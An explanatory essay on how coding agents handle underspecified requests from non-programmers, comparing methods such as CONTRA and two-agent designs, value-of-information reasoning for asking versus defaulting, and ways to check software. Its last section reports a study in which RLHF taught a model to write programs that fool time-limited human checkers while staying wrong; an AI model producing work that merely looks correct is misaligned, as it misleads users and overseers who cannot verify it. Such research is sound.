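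A more basic weakness is that programs also disagree when some of them contain mistakes. The incoherence study uses disagreement to estimate how often a model's code is wrong, and its rankings of 16 models closely match rankings based on known correct answers (a rank correlation of at least 0.92). Since disagreement tracks errors so well, it can't be a measure of ambiguity alone. If program B had miscounted the days at the end of a month, ClarifyGPT could have asked the physiotherapist about a bug.

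Programs can also differ in ways that don't matter to the user. *LHAW* (2026) addresses this for longer tasks by comparing the end states of repeated agent runs and sorting missing details into outcome-critical, divergent and benign. Repeated runs take a lot of compute, though. To apply this to a whole booking page, an agent would have to build the page several times and then find the visits, clicks and cancellations that reveal the differences.

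### What every sample leaves out

A worse problem for a non-programmer is that comparing samples cannot detect a requirement that all of them omit, because the method compares the programs only with one another and not with what the user wants. Suppose all three versions of the booking page let any logged-in patient open any record. If patient 17 asks for patient 18's record, each version displays it. Because the outputs are identical, the method treats the request as clear, and the physiotherapist receives one of the three versions. The model might not even test that input, because her request doesn't specify who may see which records.

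Writing more programs helps only if some of them include the missing rule. If each program independently includes it with probability *p*, the chance that *n* programs disagree about it is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten programs and *p* = 0.5, that is over 99%. With *p* = 0.02 it is 18%, and with *p* = 0 it is zero however many programs the model writes. Even these figures assume that one of the test inputs would reveal the difference.

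Samples do sometimes all omit the same thing. Amplifying, which benchmarks the choices coding agents make when nobody specifies them, ran twelve sessions with two agents. None of the applications limited how fast someone could try passwords, and nine accepted "a" as a password. Comparing samples might reveal the weak password rule, since the applications apparently differed on it, but it would not reveal the missing limit on login attempts. Amplifying points out that operators often add such a limit outside the application, but the physiotherapist would have to know that she needed one.

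Using a different model for some of the samples helps less than one might expect. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) notes that errors tend to be correlated between different models as well as between samples from one model. It also describes a case where a program and a separately generated statement of its expected output contain the same mistake. A more dependable remedy is to use a source outside the samples, such as a standing list of questions in the harness. The list could resemble OntoAgent's tree with access rules added, and the agent could go through it whether or not its drafts disagree. It would cover only what its writers thought of, but they would need to write it only once for all users.

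### Keeping only questions that change the program

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with possible questions instead of programs, and keeps a question only if different answers would make the software behave differently.

1. **Discovery.** A model lists possible questions in rounds. In each round it searches once with the existing list in view and once from the request alone, and then merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
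2. **Two answers.** For each question, the model writes two plausible answers that differ on that point only.
3. **Relevance and resolution.** The model drops questions that don't concern how the program must behave, and questions that the request already answers. In the second case it has to cite the text that settles the matter.
4. **Behaviour.** The model writes three programs for each answer, six in all, and CONTRA runs them on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.
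5. **Selection.** The model asks one surviving question at a time. After each reply it decides which of the others still need an answer, or stops.

In the reminder example, the reminder for a Monday appointment would go out on Sunday if the program uses the previous calendar day, and on Friday if it uses the previous working day. CONTRA would keep the question because the results differ. It would drop a question about which database should hold the appointments, because both answers lead to the same reminders. If one of the three programs for an answer miscounts the days, CONTRA uses the result that the other two agree on. This prevents much of ClarifyGPT's confusion between bugs and ambiguity, but it fails when two programs make the same mistake.

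CONTRA should also be able to catch some shared omissions. For example, the model might never add an access rule to a program unprompted, but still think to ask whether patients may see one another's records. The two answers would produce different programs, so CONTRA would keep the question. However, the relevance check could still discard it because the request never mentions records. CONTRA would also miss any omission the model doesn't think to ask about, though there are probably fewer of these.

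Fang and colleagues did not test this kind of case. They used ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming problems that comes with a list of the questions a good agent should ask. Each method could ask up to five questions per problem. Precision is the share of a method's questions that match a listed question it has not already covered, and recall is the share of the listed questions that it asks. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a method scores well only if both are high. The table gives averages over Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini.

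| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

About five in six of ClarifyGPT's questions did not match any new item on the list. The scoring is somewhat harsh on every method, because it counts any unlisted question as unnecessary, even one that a user would have welcomed.

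A second test compared CONTRA with two complete coding agents, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, all running on the model Qwen3.8-27B. CONTRA did best but still asked only 20.7% of the listed questions it should have asked, against 6.3% for Claude Code and 8.4% for OpenHands. Its F1 was 19.9%, against 9.6% for Claude Code and 10.6% for OpenHands. On problems with nothing missing, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked a needless question 5% of the time, and OpenHands did so 32.5% of the time.

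The test of behaviour is the most distinctive part of CONTRA, but it contributes less than the step that takes the user's earlier answers into account. With GPT-5-mini, removing the test lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6%, while removing that step lowered it to 26.7%. Recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9% without the test, so some good questions evidently fail it, perhaps because none of the inputs shows the difference.

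Better questions also barely improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the programs written after CONTRA's questions were correct, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% for the plain instruction. The agents may guess many of the listed points correctly without asking, and some programs will fail for reasons unrelated to the request. Doubling F1 may therefore not make a booking page noticeably better.

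Running six programs for every candidate question also takes a lot of compute. Another version tests a question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cut the number of questions tested by 66% to 96%. F1 barely changed for three of the models, but for Gemini it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%. Neither version checks whether the user could answer the question. For example, the choice of how to handle an empty list can change a program's behaviour, but the physiotherapist may not understand a question about it.

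### Giving detection to a second agent

A simpler approach is to ask the agent about the choices it is making. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A score of 0 means the request allows exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means it leaves at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user for clarification once the score reaches a set threshold. For any open detail, the instructions sensibly tell the agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option.

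*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) questions the agent later, after it has explored and planned but before it writes any code. The agent must report any requirement it decided it could handle differently from what the task states. It doesn't have to call the decision a mistake, which makes it easier to report choices it still thinks are right. In one example, the agent disclosed that it had read a requirement as allowing new data to overwrite a field, and called this "a judgment call". Both methods can reveal only what the agent has noticed or can be prompted to notice.

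In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divide the work between two agents. A Main Agent explores the files and edits the code, while an Intent Agent reads the record of the Main Agent's actions and looks for missing information. They argue that developers have largely optimised coding agents to finish tasks on their own, so an agent in the middle of an edit is not well suited to noticing that it should stop.

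A test of the two-agent design used Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in OpenHands. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, but with details missing from the issues. The two-agent system solved 69.4% of the tasks. A single agent instructed to check for gaps at every turn solved 61.2%, and an agent that could not ask questions solved 54.8%.

Another condition reached 70.4%, but secondary accounts disagree about what it was. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the research, says the agent had the complete issue. ScienceToStartup (2026), a site that summarises papers, says the agent was told the issue was incomplete and had to ask before starting. If the second account is right, telling an agent that something is missing works about as well as adding a second agent, whose contribution is to detect when something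 is missing.

The evidence that the two-agent system is calibrated, meaning that it asks when it needs to, is fairly strong. According to the same article, it asked nothing on 156 of the 500 issues (31.2%). It solved 120 of those and the agent that could not ask solved 121, so questions would have gained nothing there. On the other 344 issues, where it did ask, it solved 227 (66%), while the agent that could not ask solved about 153 (roughly 44%), judging by its total. But every issue in the test had details missing, so we can't tell from these figures how often the system would bother a user whose request was complete.

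The choice of model also affects how much the system asks. With Kimi K2.6 in place of Claude, the two-agent system also solved 69.4% of the issues, but it asked questions on 87% of them, averaging 8.7 questions each time, compared with 3.1 for Claude. The design affects when the system asks. The single agent running on Claude asked 44% of its questions late in its work, when it may already have built on a wrong guess, while the two-agent version asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

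A second agent helped less on Fang and colleagues' short problems, where the Edwards and Schuster design had an average F1 of 27.3%, only two points above the plain instruction. This may be because a short exercise gives the Intent Agent very little work to examine.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that looks for unreported decisions after the code is written. One process extracts decisions from the agent's own final report. Another reviews the request and the changed code without seeing that report. On 40 small tasks in Python projects, the two processes found 262 decisions, of which 116 came only from the independent review, 89 only from the agent's report and 57 from both. Agents should therefore use both sources to compile a full list. In this test the reviewer and the coder ran on the same model, Claude Opus 5, so both could have missed the same decisions.

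### Looking before asking

An agent can find some of the details a request omits without asking the user. *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a set of instructions for coding agents by the security company Trail of Bits, tells the agent not to ask when a quick, low-risk look can supply the missing detail. The physiotherapist's website probably lists her opening hours, treatments and prices, and her old diary shows whether two patients ever share a slot.

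Files can also reveal a requirement that every draft would omit. Suppose she uploads a patient list with a column headed "diagnosis" so that the page can recognise existing patients. She asked only for bookings and reminders, but the agent now knows that the application will hold medical information and has a concrete reason to consider who can read it.

Her past practice is weaker evidence of what she wants. If the diary shows no charges for late cancellations, she may have decided not to charge, or she may want the new page because she is tired of losing the money. The agent can tell her what it found and ask whether the page should work the same way.

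*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can accomplish through inspection. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of files and data. It can look through the folder and question a simulated client only before it starts building. For two models, the researchers also ran the tasks without the client and with the complete requirements. The table shows the share of tasks in which the software passed every acceptance test.

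| Model | Request and files only | With questions to the client | With complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Inspection appears almost useless in the first column partly because a single missed requirement fails the whole task. Li and colleagues also quizzed the models about what the client wanted and gave half marks for partial answers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 41% from the request and files alone, and 72% after questioning the client. So it had learned or guessed a good deal of what the client wanted before asking anything, but rarely enough to deliver working software.

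The researchers chose what to put in each folder, so these figures don't show how much a real client's files would reveal. The physiotherapist may well start with one sentence and an empty folder. The agent could then begin by asking for her website address, which she can supply more easily than a list of requirements.

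## Deciding whether to ask or to choose a default

Once an agent has noticed a gap that the user's files cannot fill, it can ask her or choose for her. Asking takes her time, while choosing risks building the wrong thing. Decision theorists compare the two using the value of information, which is how much an answer would reduce the expected loss from a decision. The agent should ask when that reduction outweighs the time the question takes.

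### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can't tell whether the physiotherapist's booking page needs one diary or a separate diary for each of several colleagues. (The numbers in this example are invented.) It estimates that one diary is 70% likely and several are 30% likely. If it builds the wrong version, she will spend 60 minutes explaining, waiting and checking again. Answering a question would take her 2 minutes.

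If the agent acts now, it should build the page for one diary, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. Asking would reduce that loss to zero if her answer is certain to be right. Since asking takes 2 minutes, the agent should ask.

Now suppose the gap is whether the calendar's weeks start on Monday or Sunday, with the same probabilities. She would notice a wrong choice at once and could correct it in a minute. An answer would save 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 minutes on average, so the agent should use a default. The agent is as uncertain as before, but a mistake would waste less time.

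In general, let L(a) be the loss from building version *a*, and *c* the cost of the question. The agent should ask when

min E[L(a)] − E[min E[L(a) | answer]] > c

Here min E[L(a)] is the expected loss from the agent's best choice now, and E[min E[L(a) | answer]] is the expected loss from its best choice after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. If a mistake would waste 60 minutes, a question that takes 2 minutes is worth asking even when the agent is 96% sure, because the expected loss from not asking is 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 minutes.

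The loss from a wrong default has to include harm to people other than the user. If a reminder reveals a patient's treatment to a relative, the physiotherapist loses no time until somebody complains. An agent that counted only her time would treat the choice of reminder as no more important than which day the week starts on.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Interface designers faced the same decision long before coding agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something, and used it to choose whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

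Each option has one utility if the user wants the appointment and another if not. The expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. These utilities are again invented:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.29, ask when *p* is between 0.29 and 0.78, and act when *p* is higher. Asking is best in the middle range because a needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, and a question before a wanted action is only a small nuisance.

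These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should require more confidence before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm and the threshold falls. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time to read long messages before accepting help with them, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. A coding agent has a similar reason to ask its questions soon after the request, while the physiotherapist is still at her screen.

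Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. A coding agent that hasn't been given the clinic's policy on late cancellations could make the page show the clinic's phone number to anyone who tries to cancel on the day of the appointment. The owner then decides each case herself until she settles on a rule.

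LookOut asked users whether they wanted to schedule a meeting, which anyone can answer about themselves. Many of the questions a coding agent could ask require knowledge of software that these users don't have.

### When the user would be guessing

In the earlier example, the physiotherapist might give the wrong answer when the agent asks whether she needs one diary or several. The table applies if she is equally likely to answer correctly whichever version she needs, and if the agent does what she tells it.

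| Chance that her answer is right | Expected loss after asking (minutes) | Saving, before the cost of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 18 |
| 90% | 6 | 12 |
| 70% | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | −12 |

If *r* is the chance that she is right and *q* the chance that the agent's own best guess is right, following her answer saves (*r* − *q*) × 60 minutes, so asking helps only if she is more likely to be right than the agent. If *r* is 70%, the same as *q*, her answer saves no time and the question takes two minutes of hers. If *r* is 50%, the agent could limit the damage by ignoring her answer, but an agent that has just asked for an instruction will probably follow it.

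An agent can get much more reliable answers by asking about the clinic instead of the code. A user's answer to "Do you need a multi-provider schema?" might be no better than a guess, but they should be able to answer "Does anyone else see patients at your practice?" reliably.

Rewording a question doesn't help when the user has no relevant knowledge. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which of two ways of storing passwords is right, and a mistake would take 60 minutes to repair. If the agent decides without asking, the expected repair time is 3 minutes. If it asks and follows the user's random guess, the expected repair time rises to 30 minutes. Asking therefore replaces a good decision with a bad one and makes the user appear responsible for it, even though it may look respectful.

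The agent should ask about the user's goals and policies, and make the technical choices itself. When a technical choice affects something the user cares about, the agent can ask about that effect, such as whether text reminders are worth paying for when email would be free.

The calculation above leaves out questions that ask for permission. Even if the agent is almost certain that the physiotherapist wants her patients to receive reminders, it should check with her before sending the first batch, because the messages go out in her name and she can't take them back.

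### What makes a good default

A good default is unlikely to be wrong and does little damage if it is. It helps if the default is easy to reverse, safe for people outside the conversation, usual for the purpose, and disclosed in plain words.

The Model Spec (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants old promotional emails deleted. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover any that matter. On the booking page, the agent can likewise mark an appointment as cancelled and keep the record. OpenAI also prefers actions that the assistant can easily undo over actions that the user would have to undo. This matters more for a non-programmer, who may be unable to undo a code change herself.

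The best time to ask how the software should store information is before real information goes in, because a choice that is easy to reverse today may become harder to reverse later. Before anyone has booked, splitting one diary into several might take an hour. After three months, the agent would also have to move hundreds of appointments into the right diaries, and any error would affect patients.

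Protecting third parties can justify a default that the user is less likely to want. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the physiotherapist would like reminders to name the treatment. If the agent leaves it out and she wanted it, adding it takes 5 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes. If the agent includes it and she didn't want it, which has a 30% chance, patients lose some privacy. Nobody can convert that loss precisely into minutes, but leaving the treatment out is the better default if the harm is worse than losing about 12 minutes (0.3 × 12 = 3.6). The safe default also makes it less urgent to ask her, since even a perfect answer would save only 3.5 minutes on average.

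A usual choice is more likely to match what the user would have said if asked. OpenAI tells its models to assume that people have goals and preferences similar to those of an average, reasonable person. For the booking page, the agent should follow what clinics usually do, which may differ from what coding agents usually build. Most of the applications in Amplifying's benchmark accepted "a" as a password, but an agent shouldn't allow that just because it is common. If the usual choice and the safe one conflict, the agent should take the safe one.

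When an agent discloses a default, the user can correct a wrong guess before it causes much trouble. Only someone who reads code would understand "I set the cancellation window constant to 24 hours." The physiotherapist could use this version: "Patients can cancel online until the day before. After that, the page asks them to ring you. Tell me if you'd like a different cut-off."

The agent cannot disclose every decision it makes. Fang and colleagues' plugin found six or seven decisions in the average small task, and a whole application would contain many more. The agent's message to the owner should cover only the choices she might disagree with, and the rest could go in a file for any programmer who later works on the page. The agent should list its main assumptions before a long build as well as at the end, because correcting one after the build may mean rebuilding.

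Trail of Bits combines questions and defaults in its instructions for coding agents. The agent asks one to five essential questions, preferring those that rule out whole branches of work. It marks a recommended option for each, includes "Not sure - use default" where that helps, and lets the user accept every recommendation by replying "defaults". It restates the choices in plain language before starting.

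This makes answering quick, but a user who replies "defaults" without reading has told the agent nothing about what she wants. The restatement gives her some protection if she reads it. The sample questions also suit programmers better than the physiotherapist, since one is whether to "refactor while touching the area".

If the user tells the agent to go ahead without her answers to its questions, Trail of Bits still has it list its assumptions and wait for her to confirm them. That seems appropriate before an hour of work that is hard to undo, but excessive for a draft she will see in five minutes.

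### How well models guess what nobody stated

Choosing a default means guessing an unstated requirement, and models are only moderately good at this. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested three models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of model errors. They kept a requirement only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

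The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and checked the outputs against all 20. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs for that prompt satisfied it. The models guessed the unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases.

This average combines very different rates for different kinds of requirement. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations. A weather warning, for instance, matters only for some trips. Much of what the physiotherapist leaves out is conditional too, such as what happens when a patient cancels late or arrives for a first visit without a referral.

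The guesses were also unstable. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was left out as when it was stated. After a change to another version of a model, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, although the prompts had not changed.

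This suggests that a booking-page default the owner likes may disappear when she returns six months later and a newer model rewrites part of the code. Once she accepts a default, the agent should write it down as a requirement.

However, listing every requirement in a prompt can make models miss more of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 satisfied an average of 98.7% of requirements when each requirement was given alone. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend stating the requirements that a model would otherwise miss, and regularly checking the rest.

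These models are old, and current ones probably guess better and keep track of more instructions. The three main tasks also produce text instead of software, though a smaller test used a coding agent that builds websites. With a prompt that users of the editor Cursor had shared, the agent met 44.1% of the requirements on average, and the best automatically improved prompt raised this to 53.5%. Yang and colleagues consider unstated requirements less of a problem for someone who needs one good answer than for a developer whose prompt must work many times. The physiotherapist makes her request only once, but the software has to work for every patient who books, so her position is closer to the developer's.

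### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary use, covering about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but the agent's own stops increased faster, and it asked more often than users interrupted.

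Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of them would ask more often even without that awareness. The counts don't measure whether Claude asked about the right decisions.

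Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The commonest were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could manage the rest alone | 7% |
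| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. The physiotherapist can make such a choice if the approaches differ in how the page works, such as whether it confirms bookings at once or waits for her approval, but not if they differ only in how the code is organised.

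She would also have trouble interrupting for the most common reason, because she has no technical corrections to offer. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

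That strategy requires a user who can tell when something has gone wrong. Anthropic notes that software suits it unusually well because people can test and review the output, and that the change may be slower in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. Software is one of those fields for a non-programmer. The figures don't separate non-programmers from professionals, but someone who can't spot a mistake in the code has to rely more on the agent to stop and ask.

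### What developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI's published rules allow both asking and guessing. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate while avoiding trivial ones. When the model acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should be cautious and minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. This is close to the value-of-information calculation, with extra weight on permanent harm.

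For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with the dates, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before it books anything.

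A coding agent could do the same for the physiotherapist in one message. It might propose one diary, forty-minute follow-up visits and email reminders, and promise not to contact real patients until she approves. She can correct any of these in a few words.

OpenAI added the rules for agents in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to them in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. The general rule about stating assumptions and asking questions has less force than the rules for agents. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists it as a guideline, which means context can override it even without an explicit instruction. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model can therefore tell the model to ask fewer questions.

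Models also don't always follow their stated rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it. In its own tests, OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover every kind of behaviour in the Model Spec, so they are weak evidence about asking in particular.

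Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on both. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

The instructions in the harness are more specific. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* compares the system prompts of four coding agents as of early 2026. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that developers give the model before the user types anything.

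| Agent | What its developers told it about asking |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI, with GPT-5.2 | Keep going until the task is completely resolved, and overcome obstacles without the user |
| Claude Code | Use a dedicated question tool to clarify instructions, check assumptions and get decisions |
| Gemini CLI | In interactive mode, confirm before going clearly beyond the request; in non-interactive mode, do not ask |
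| Cursor CLI | State assumptions and continue unless blocked |

nilenso concludes that Codex is built to complete tasks, while Claude Code is built to keep the user's consent. The difference may be shrinking. OpenAI dropped the sections on persistence from the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for programming, probably because it had trained the behaviour into the model. The prompt for the next version describes an agent that collaborates with the user.

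How much an agent asks depends on more than its prompt. Wang and colleagues let each agent they tested ask up to a fixed number of questions, and Cursor CLI asked nearly that many.

The prompts also differ on how much to add when a request is vague, which affects a non-programmer as much as how many questions the agent asks. OpenAI told Codex that it could be ambitious in a new project, and to add "high-value, creative touches" when the scope is vague. The physiotherapist's empty folder and one-sentence request meet both conditions, so she could end up with the sprawling clinic-management system she didn't want.

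Anthropic told Claude Code to make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, and not to add configurability. This protects her from unwanted features, but it also discourages the agent from adding a settings page where she could change the cancellation cut-off herself. More seriously, an agent that interpreted "requested" narrowly could leave out protections she never thought to mention. The exception for clearly necessary changes should cover keeping patient records private, if the agent recognises the need.

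### The case against asking

A question that takes two minutes to answer can delay the work for much longer. If the physiotherapist starts the agent at nine and then sees patients until noon, a question at five past nine could hold up the work for nearly three hours. The agent can avoid most of this delay by asking its important questions before she leaves. If another comes up later, it can work on parts that don't depend on the answer, or use a reversible default and flag it for her to review.

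Questions also tire people, which makes their answers worse. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Trivial questions can tire users, which reduces the value of asking important ones. Suppose the agent has five questions like the one about diaries, and the physiotherapist would answer each correctly 90% of the time. Asking all five saves 5 × 12 = 60 minutes. If the agent first asks her a string of questions about colours and layout, which it could have guessed, and her accuracy falls to 80%, asking the five saves only 5 × 6 = 30 minutes.

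Some users may give up when a tool starts by asking questions. Anthropic's study counts stops and interruptions but does not show how many people left after a question. Bad guesses also drive people away. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, non-developers were more likely than professionals to abandon a task because they couldn't understand the code after an error. Showing something useful early, such as a rough page with two or three questions beside it, may reduce both risks.

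The most serious objection is that agents are getting faster and better at guessing. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Success can therefore rise while human involvement falls. But these users were experts and the tool was improving, so the figures don't show that asking fewer questions causes better results.

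Asking saves less time when builds are fast. If a wrong build wastes 6 minutes of the physiotherapist's time instead of 60, a perfect answer about the diaries saves only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 minutes, and the agent should build its best guess and let her react. This is a good reason to ask fewer questions about anything she can see and correct herself.

The argument that an agent can quickly redo a wrong choice is much weaker when the user can't see or can't undo the effects. A faster agent can rewrite reminder code in seconds, but it can't recall a message that told a patient's employer about their treatment. If a booking page silently loses one booking in fifty, the harm depends mainly on how long it takes someone to notice.

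## Showing a non-programmer whether the software works

A booking page that loses one booking in fifty can look faultless on its first day. The physiotherapist will book herself in, find the appointment in her diary and conclude that the page works. She needs better evidence, in a form she can judge without reading code.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration follows the expected path, with one user, an ordinary date and a good connection. Errors that the agent's own tests miss tend to occur outside these conditions. For example, a patient who loses phone signal just after pressing "book" sees no confirmation, presses again, and may end up with two appointments. In Britain, a reminder task set for 1:30 a.m. may run twice on the night the clocks go back and not at all on the night they go forward.

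Problems caused by simultaneous use are even harder to notice. Suppose that for each booking, the page checks that the slot is free and then saves the appointment.

1. Patient A presses "book" for Tuesday at ten. The page checks the diary and finds the slot free.
2. A fraction of a second later, patient B presses "book" for the same slot. The page has not yet saved A's appointment, so it finds the slot free again.
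3. The page saves A's appointment and sends a confirmation.
4. The page saves B's appointment and sends another.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which operations finish. The usual fix is a database rule that blocks a second appointment for the same slot, regardless of the result of the page's check.

Repeated trials can find faults that occur at random, but it may take many of them. If the page loses one booking in fifty, ten trial bookings have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ chance of revealing the fault, or about 18%. The physiotherapist would need 149 for a 95% chance. No number of trials will reveal the double booking if she is working alone at one screen, because she never presses "book" twice at the same moment.

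### What users do when something fails

Some faults produce an error message. Karpathy's original description of vibe coding, quoted in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), includes pasting in such messages without comment because "usually that fixes it". Sarkar and Drosos watched programmers paste them in with the words "Please fix it". But when this failed, those programmers could form a theory about the cause and inspect the code.

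*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 videos about vibe coding, including seven recorded coding sessions. V5, a coder without formal training, spent nearly five hours on a web application and never opened a file. At one point V5 sent 31 prompts in a row over about an hour, each containing only an error message.

V5 also ran into a race condition and suggested delaying database writes instead of using locks, which make one operation wait until another has finished. On the booking page, a delay between checking a slot and saving the booking would make double bookings more likely, because the slot would look free for longer. An agent should therefore treat a non-programmer's proposed technical fix as a sign that something is wrong and look for the cause. It can ask her what she pressed, what she expected and what appeared, because she can answer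 those questions better than she can interpret an error message.

V5 is one person, performing for an audience. But across the seven sessions, both V5 and one other coder repeated requests without adding information in nearly 40% of their prompts. The other coder was a professional programmer who never read the code and knew little about the 3D graphics involved. Most coders who read the code or knew the field repeated themselves this way in under 20% of their prompts.

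*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary-school teacher in Bucharest wrote a long specification, in Romanian, for an application to manage school trips. Google AI Studio built it in about seven minutes, but testing it took her and her co-author more than 24 hours of work.

They found that the calendar control refused birth dates that broke her rules, but the form accepted the same dates when someone typed them. A pupil's age did not update when the birth date was changed. One class could book the same trip twice on one day, and a trip could be dated in the year 1. The headings in one table of totals were off by one column.

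Anyone who knows how school trips work could recognise these faults, and the teacher's written rules gave her something to test against. But her co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements and tested the database design. They report no repairs because they were still collecting the faults to send back to the AI, and they left the results for a later paper. The case is evidence that a non-programmer with enough time and a clear specification can find many errors, but it doesn't show whether she could get them fixed.

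### When training rewards approval

People's limited checking can also affect what a model learns. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, so it may reward a program for looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten students who knew Python and had ten minutes to judge each program. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the researchers imitated the students' checking by rewarding a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest.

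The share of the model's programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although the programs were barely more correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students mistakenly approved rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests the students wrote despite being partly wrong.

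Later work has weakened this evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examined the study's code and found that in the question-answering half, the model usually saw too little of a story to answer questions about it. With this and other problems corrected in one setting, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared.

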